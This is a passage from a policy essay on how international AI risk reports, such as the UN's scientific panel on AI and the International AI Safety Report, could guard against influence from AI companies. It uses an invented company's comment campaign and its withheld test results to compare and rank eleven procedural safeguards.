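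On 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI, the British outlet Byline Times published a more serious accusation. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but no other news outlet seems to have reported this, so it deserves some caution.

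The UN might have meant by such an acknowledgement that the ties compromised the panel's work, or that some members had declared interests and the panel was managing them. The second meaning would fit Kahl's account, because people agree to a recusal only when there is a conflict of interest. Published declarations would have let readers judge the accusation. A member with such ties might exaggerate AI's risks or play them down, because people who fund AI companies often also fund research on AI's dangers.

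The panel does not seem to have published rules of procedure or a conflict-of-interest policy since then. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page promises consultations and further engagement with scientists. In November the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that thematic briefs were under way and that the UN meeting the next annual report will inform is scheduled for 3–4 May 2027. The United Nations (2026) calls that report the panel's first comprehensive one. To give outsiders as long to review a full draft as the IPCC does, the panel would have to finish the draft by about the end of February.

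### When the companies hold the evidence

The cement engineer in the earlier example could dispute a published figure with a survey of sixty plants, and an independent researcher could measure the plants again. Outsiders have a harder time checking claims about AI. They can test a released model but usually can't inspect its training data, and they can't test models that a company uses only internally. Ressa told journalists in July that only the developers can see how these systems behave in the real world, and "everyone else gets what they choose to share".

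The report by Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel's report both depend on material from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues describe how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Their evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks includes security analyses by AI companies. The UN panel calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic".

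Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel warns against developers assessing themselves but then relies on what developers publish. Their example of benchmark scores is fair. Their other example, an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months, is weaker because it seems to come from METR, a non-profit that runs its own tests, though developers sometimes grant it access. A more hostile critic, the blogger behind flyingpenguin, complains in *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* that the passage on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model cites two Anthropic pages and a blog post by a partner in Anthropic's own security programme. The blogger has a long-running grievance about these claims, but readers can check the complaint against the panel's reference list.

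Review comments do little to fix missing evidence. If a developer runs twenty tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon and publishes only the fourteen with reassuring results, reviewers could check all fourteen and find nothing wrong. Only someone inside the company would know about the other six, and that person has probably signed a confidentiality agreement.

Confidentiality can also lead a report to overstate risks. A company reviewer may know that engineers have fixed a weakness described in last year's papers, but may not be allowed to share the data. An IPCC author could reject such a comment for lack of published support. The AI field moves quickly, so the 2024 procedures accept sources without peer review, and AI report authors have less reason to require published support. They must either take the company's word or publish a finding that may be out of date.

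Report writers also cannot correct for an AI company's motives as easily as WHO could for those of sugar producers, who wanted a weaker guideline. An AI company may play down a danger to avoid regulation. It may also exaggerate one, because a model that is alarmingly good at hacking sounds like a powerful product, or because the warning would count against competitors that let anyone download their models. Writers could therefore still be misled if they discounted every reassuring claim from industry and accepted every alarming one.

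Many of the people best able to judge these claims work for AI companies. If the UN panel barred them, as WHO does, it would lose four members who know how large companies build and test AI. Barring them would not make the remaining members independent of industry, which funds much university research. Savarese is both Salesforce's chief scientist and a Stanford professor, so a rule based on employers would have to specify which position counts.

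## Which safeguards would matter for AI risk assessments?

AI companies have information that a risk report needs, but they also have an interest in its conclusions. A good safeguard would let the report use their information while limiting how much that interest affects the conclusions. Eleven safeguards seem worth considering, and most are already used in some form by the IPCC, IPBES or WHO. Few researchers have tested any of them, so a practical way to compare them is to ask which problems each would catch in a realistic case.

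### Four hundred comments from one company

Suppose the authors of an annual AI report send out a draft chapter on cyberattacks. One sentence reads "AI agents can break into a small company's network without human help." Company K, an invented firm that sells AI agents, organises 400 comments on the chapter:

| Number | Content |
|---|---|
| 150 | Typing errors, punctuation and layout |
| 200 | Ten requests to soften findings, each sent by the same twenty people: twelve employees, five members of a trade association, two consultants and a researcher whose work K funds |
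| 49 | Technical points about two specialised pages near the end, mostly citing K's own papers |
| 1 | A correction: K has fixed a weakness in its agent that the draft describes, but the proof is confidential |

Nine of the ten repeated requests have no good evidence behind them. The tenth is right, because the research behind the sentence about small companies tested agents only on an undefended simulated network, and the text should include that limitation.

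Two other events do not appear in any review comment. K ran twenty safety tests on its agent and published only the fourteen with reassuring results. Before the draft existed, a K employee on the writing team persuaded colleagues to drop a planned section on criminals who steal models from their developers.

K's 400 comments are more than the 391 that the IPCC's chapter on Central and South America received from everyone in its first round. If the authors spent five minutes answering each one, they would need 33 hours and would spend as much time on a missing comma as on the confidential correction.

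### Publishing the comments, the answers and the drafts

If the authors published every comment with their answer, as the IPCC and IPBES do, anyone could see that twenty people had made the same ten requests, and which requests had succeeded. This would come too late to stop a bad concession, but it might make authors more reluctant to grant one. It would also do more good in an annual report than at the IPCC, because authors could correct a mistake in the next year's edition. IPCC reports take six to seven years, according to Oweke.

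Nobody seems to have compared similar reports with and without published comments, so there is no direct evidence that publication makes authors more careful. But publication does let outsiders study the review process. Without the IPCC's files, nobody could have worked out that Vincent Gray wrote most of the rejected comments on one chapter, or measured how often authors accept requests from their own country's government.

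Answering every review comment would be manageable. If each of the 48 organisations that reviewed the International AI Safety Report sent 50 comments, answering all 2,400 at five minutes each would take 200 hours, or less than seven hours for each of the report's 30 or more writers. Palutikof and colleagues want the IPCC to put comments and answers beside each chapter, as the journal *eLife* does, and to make them searchable, so that readers can follow one reviewer's comments from draft to draft. An AI report could do this from its first year by starting with a simple spreadsheet.

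Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel to publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, the evidence people submitted and answers to feedback. The answers seem the most valuable. The panel held a three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones in the three months before its preliminary report. Publishing a record of each would be a lot of work, and members who wanted to speak frankly might move to private calls. A short explanation of each major decision would give readers most of the benefit.

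Comments are hard to interpret without the draft they refer to, as PRI's comments on the confidential IPBES summary showed. Publishing the draft also exposes changes that nobody requested in writing. If "can" became "may" in a sentence that had attracted no comments, a reader could ask whether this was ordinary editing or whether K. had requested it by phone.

The draft already exists, so publishing it alongside the final report takes almost no extra work. Authors would have to withhold passages that reviewers considered dangerous, such as details that could help someone build a weapon. They should also publish the original outline, which would show that the section on stolen models was cut, though not who had argued against it.

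Drafts could also come out earlier. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that the panel's working groups publish preliminary drafts of their reports, then finalise them after consulting a central committee of experts. Outsiders could then object before the text was final. But newspapers would report findings that the working groups might later withdraw.

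### Naming senders and answering arguments

K's twenty commenters look more independent than they are. The authors could identify the twelve employees from their affiliations, but they would need funding information to connect the consultants and the university researcher to K. A one-line declaration of employer and funder, like the one suggested earlier for IPCC reviewers, would provide that information.

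Palutikof and colleagues want the IPCC to keep naming reviewers, as a guard against campaigns by people who deny climate change. They also describe an alternative in which reviewers stay anonymous until the report comes out. That would stop the report's authors from deferring to famous names, but they also wouldn't know if twenty comments came from one company. Staff who could see the names could solve this by telling the authors which comments were connected.

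Critics of disclosure reasonably doubt that it changes much by itself. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* examined what 593 peer reviewers of journal articles had declared. Only 16 reported a conflict, while 170 made no statement either way. The figures don't show whether few reviewers had conflicts or few admitted to them.

It is also unclear what readers do with a declaration. Lippert, Callaham and Lo (2011), in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, wrote that nobody had studied how reviewers use the conflicts that authors disclose. Journals have run randomised trials of naming reviewers, collected in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, but these measured outcomes such as review quality. In one, an Indian medical journal told one reviewer in each pair that the other would learn their name. Such a trial cannot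 show whether authors become more sceptical of a claim when they know who paid for it.

Disclosure has a more definite use when staff group duplicate comments. They could combine K's 200 repeated requests into ten and list the senders under each one. A copy-editor could deal with the 150 small corrections. The authors' work would then look like this:

- ten arguments at 30 minutes each: 5 hours
- 49 technical comments at 15 minutes each: 12¼ hours
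- one confidential correction: 1 hour

The total is about 18 hours instead of 33, and the authors can spend half an hour considering each argument instead of writing twenty separate five-minute replies to it. They are also more likely to notice that the tenth request is right, because they can no longer dismiss it unread as part of a campaign.

There is better evidence for grouping similar comments than for most other safeguards. American regulators already group mass letters, and larger campaigns there do no better than smaller ones. The main risk is that the staff or language model sorting the comments might merge some that look alike but make different points. Publishing the groups with the senders' names, which WHO left out for its sugars guideline, would let reviewers object if their comments were wrongly grouped.

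### Checking the authors' answers and the neglected pages

An AI report could appoint two review editors for each chapter to check the authors' answers to review comments, as the IPCC does. Someone other than the chapter's authors should choose them. The International AI Safety Report has three main chapters, so it would need six people.

Safeguards would be most useful if they checked accepted requests as carefully as rejected ones. K will complain if the authors reject a good point, but if they accept a bad one, the people it disadvantages won't know to complain. A review editor could check every accepted request that weakened a finding and came from a company with a stake in it. For K, that would mean checking at most ten arguments and a few technical points, which might take two days.

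The IPCC's experience with review editors is discouraging because they have varied so much in diligence. Review editors for an AI report may need pay and a narrower task. They should also declare their interests. None of the 31 named journal editors covered by *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* had made a statement about theirs.

A review editor who is not a specialist would struggle with K's 49 comments on the two technical pages. If nobody else has commented on those pages, the authors will hear only K's view. Palutikof and colleagues propose that the IPCC recruit a small group of reviewers for each chapter who would agree to read every draft in full. The IPCC would name them on the chapter's title page, as the US National Academies do in their reports, and might pay them in cash or with access to journals. The reviewers would meet the authors in meetings chaired by a review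 editor, and specialists could take the sections closest to their work.

This directly addresses the thin reviewing of later pages that the same researchers measured. Recruitment can also change who takes part. About 16% of the expert reviewers of the IPCC's report on land registered from African countries, and the organiser of an online course for reviewers credited the course with about half of them.

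Hiring four reviewers for each of three chapters, for five days each at £500 a day, would cost £30,000, about 4% of the British government's contract with Mila to recruit experts for the International AI Safety Report. Finding independent reviewers may be harder than paying them, because many specialists in AI agents work for AI companies or depend on their grants. The reviewers would need to declare their interests too, and a chapter might need two reviewers who depend on different companies.

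### Using what companies know

Keeping company employees off the writing team would have prevented K's most successful move, which was getting the section on stolen models dropped before there was a draft to comment on. An outline would have revealed the loss only later. Bengio and colleagues had no AI company employees among their writers, so an annual report can be written without them, though the UN panel does not exclude them.

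No study seems to have tested whether this would change the findings. The stronger argument is that influence at this stage leaves no record, while a bad comment from the same employee would be on file.

Morse and colleagues proposed excluding from the central committee anyone who worked for a company or government or received substantial consulting fees from one. That would have ruled out Savarese of Salesforce, for example, despite his post at Stanford. But it would have allowed former employees, and the proposal has no rule about shares. Someone who left an AI company last year might own enough of its stock to have a larger financial interest in it than a current employee.

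The committee would have based its report on the work of four groups of 15 to 20 experts, with up to three members in each group who had ties to industry. Three members would be 15–20% of a group, compared with 10% of the UN panel, where four of the 40 members are big-company employees. A company employee in one of those groups could still have argued for dropping the section on stolen models. A better compromise would be to let members with industry ties answer questions but not choose the topics or write the findings.

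Members of the UN panel serve until 2029, so the panel cannot easily exclude company staff before then, but it could publish recusals. Employees would stay out of passages about their employer and its competitors, since Google DeepMind, for example, has an interest in what the panel writes about OpenAI. Tucker and colleagues want a standing committee to manage such conflicts, which seems right. The committee could examine all 40 declarations in a few days.

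Excluding companies would shut out people who build AI agents and know which tests have become too easy and which weaknesses matter in practice. Some of this knowledge never gets into papers, but most of it can reach the authors in other ways. Morse and colleagues propose separate industry and civil society councils that would meet at least three times a year and see the working draft. They think companies would share more if the meetings were regular. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also calls for more sustained dialogue with developers, because existing meetings are partial and ad hoc.

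A separate round for factual corrections would be simpler. The report's staff would send each company only the passages about its own products, with their sources, and give it two weeks to point out errors. The company could not comment on conclusions in this round. The staff would publish its requests and the answers, and give the same passages to an outside critic so that the company was not the only one commenting on them.

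This would have handled K's genuine correction well, except for the confidential proof. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that trusted intermediaries, such as government AI safety institutes, could receive companies' data and filter, combine or anonymise it before sharing it. An institute could test K's agent and confirm the repair without publishing K's data. If possible, it should not be the UK institute, which helps run the report, because critics may then say that the report's own staff checked the evidence.

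A correction round also has risks. It would warn K about unwelcome findings in time to lobby against them or prepare a publicity campaign. A company that had already received one concession might treat the round as the start of a negotiation. A fixed deadline and published requests would reduce these problems but not remove them. No research seems to show how often such rounds correct errors. In the closest example, the Canadian Sugar Institute helped WHO fix an overstatement by quoting the evidence accurately.

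Funders can also influence a report without commenting on it. Tucker and colleagues propose pooled funding for the UN panel, so that nobody can link a government's donation to a particular output. They also propose a firewall between the panel and its secretariat in the UN's digital technology office. The panel already has a partial firewall, because its three drafting and editing staff answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. Pooled funding seems sensible, but it would not protect the panel from a donor that threatened to withdraw its money, as the Sugar Association wanted the United States to do with WHO. The panel also could not adopt pooled funding without governments' agreement.

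### Evidence that only the company has

WHO commissions its systematic reviews from separate research teams. This limits selective reading, because an author who dislikes a study can't leave it out unnoticed. It would also help with K's technical comments, because a review team would already have assessed K's papers alongside everyone else's and the authors would not have to judge 49 comments from scratch.

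Systematic reviews are slow, and a search that ends in January could miss the most important AI models released that spring. Pouget and colleagues add that much important work on advanced AI never goes through peer review, so reviewers would have to judge the quality of blog posts, company reports and unpublished data. An annual report could commission reviews on two or three disputed questions, such as how much AI agents help attackers, and repeat the same searches each year, which should take much less work after the first year.

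The two international AI reports overlap a good deal, which limits how well they can check each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers on the report by Bengio and colleagues and members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel also cites the other report as evidence, with two entries in its reference list. A separate review team would be more useful if it had no members in common with either.

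But even the best review team would find only K's fourteen published tests. Labels could at least show readers where a finding comes from. Bengio and colleagues already put an asterisk on references that AI companies published or whose authors mostly work for those companies. Of the first 50 references, 33 have an asterisk, partly because the report begins by describing current models, and companies write most of the documents about those models.

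The asterisk that marks industry sources is a good start but incomplete. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in most language models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google. "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback", a 2022 paper written mostly by OpenAI staff, has none either. The asterisks may be missing because both papers appeared in conference proceedings.

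A more serious limitation is that a minister needs to know about the finding, but the asterisk describes only the source. If a sentence cites five papers and three have asterisks, readers cannot tell whether the claim would still be supported without the companies' evidence. The authors could instead write next to the finding: "Based on the developer's own tests. Fourteen published; number run not disclosed." This would not reveal the other six tests, but it might prompt K to disclose the number, and a false answer would be a serious risk for K.

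WHO made a similar change when it put its evidence ratings beside its sugar recommendations. The UN panel's references are unmarked. Tucker and colleagues, who object to the panel's reliance on developers' evidence, also recommend standard terms for confidence and uncertainty. The panel could use both source labels and standard terms in its next report, since its members already know where their evidence comes from.

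### Recording disagreement

If K's employee were on the panel and wanted to change "can break into" to "may be able to break into", the other members might agree in order to reach consensus. If the panel recorded dissent, they could keep the sentence and add a footnote giving the employee's name, employer and reasons. Recorded dissent also protects a lone member who thinks the majority has given in to industry.

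The procedures for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) already let advisers record dissent in footnotes, and ask the writers to explain where and why experts disagree. According to Pouget and colleagues, Ireland's representative dissented in the 2024 interim report, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative", but did not identify a disputed finding or cite evidence. Requiring dissenters to do so would make footnotes more useful and make it harder for a company to manufacture doubt.

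Morse and colleagues would also let the industry council add footnotes, but only if all its members agreed. Since AI companies compete and often disagree about regulation, K could not easily add one by itself. Morse and colleagues' rule that reports should include all credible positions is more doubtful, because somebody has to decide what counts as credible. In the 1990s, oil companies could have used such a rule to argue for including their own positions on climate change.

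The UN panel would benefit most from recording dissent, because its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its preliminary report did not record where members differed. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to present competing views with the basis for each, and to publish what it counts as consensus. Doing so would take a few pages.

### Can an annual report afford all this?

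The most serious objection to procedural safeguards is that they take time. Pouget and colleagues argued that one process cannot be fast, inclusive and scientifically rigorous at once, and recommended two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years with governments closely involved, while independent academics would write a quick annual report on advanced AI. Governments instead made the UN report annual and left its text to its scientific panel. Scientists now write both reports quickly, and neither schedule leaves time for a review like the IPCC's.

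Most of the safeguards would add little time to an assessment. Labels, footnotes and published drafts need hardly any, and others can run at the same time. The UN panel could give outside reviewers three weeks, run the companies' correction round during the same period, spend a week on answers and give review editors another week to check them. For the meeting on 3 May 2027, it would need a full draft by 29 March, or earlier to allow for layout and translation.

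A three-week review period would exclude some people who have other jobs, particularly reviewers working in a second language. Shorter chapters would help. Palutikof and colleagues found that IPCC drafts can run to nearly 100 pages. They suggest limiting length early and adding detailed contents lists so that specialists can find the relevant sections. They also think narrower reports would attract fewer but more relevant comments.

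The panel's thematic briefs have to appear even faster. For these, the panel might only need to allow a few days for factual corrections, label evidence from developers and note any dissent, if it published the comments and answers afterwards.

### Which safeguards should come first?

The safeguards below rank higher if they address serious kinds of influence, have some evidence behind them and cost little. They also rank higher if they make other safeguards work.

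| Rank | Safeguard | Main reason | Could the UN panel use it by May 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published comments and answers | Lets outsiders check the authors' decisions | Yes |
| 2 | Published drafts | Shows changes nobody requested in writing | Yes |
| 3 | Companies off the writing team | Prevents influence that leaves no record | Only by published recusals |
| 4 | Labels on developers' own evidence | Deals with the main weakness of AI evidence | Yes |
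| 5 | Correction round for companies | Keeps their knowledge without making them authors | Yes, in two weeks |
| 6 | Naming employers and funders | Reveals connected comments | Yes |
| 7 | Grouping duplicates | Saves time for real arguments | Yes |
| 8 | Recorded dissent | Stops one member from softening a finding for everyone | Yes |
| 9 | Paid reviewers for neglected pages | Gives authors a second view on specialised claims | For a few sections |
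| 10 | Independent evidence reviews | Limit selective reading, but are slow | For one question at most |
| 11 | Review editors | Depend heavily on individual diligence | Yes, with a narrow task |

The order of the top three safeguards is debatable, and someone who thinks company authors have already shaped the UN panel's work would put removing them first. Publishing review comments and drafts comes first here because neither AI report seems to do it, the IPCC has shown that it works on a much larger scale, and it could provide the evidence to settle the argument about company authors.

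Grouping saves the most time in K's case but ranks only seventh, because the number of comments is probably not the main danger. Two of K's most harmful moves, the dropped section and the unpublished tests, involved no comments. Independent evidence reviews would rank much higher for a report that appeared every five years.

Review editors are the lowest priority among these safeguards because outsiders can do part of their job when authors' answers to review comments are published. Review editors would matter more if the answers had to stay secret, for example in a chapter on biological weapons, because someone independent would then have to read them on the public's behalf.
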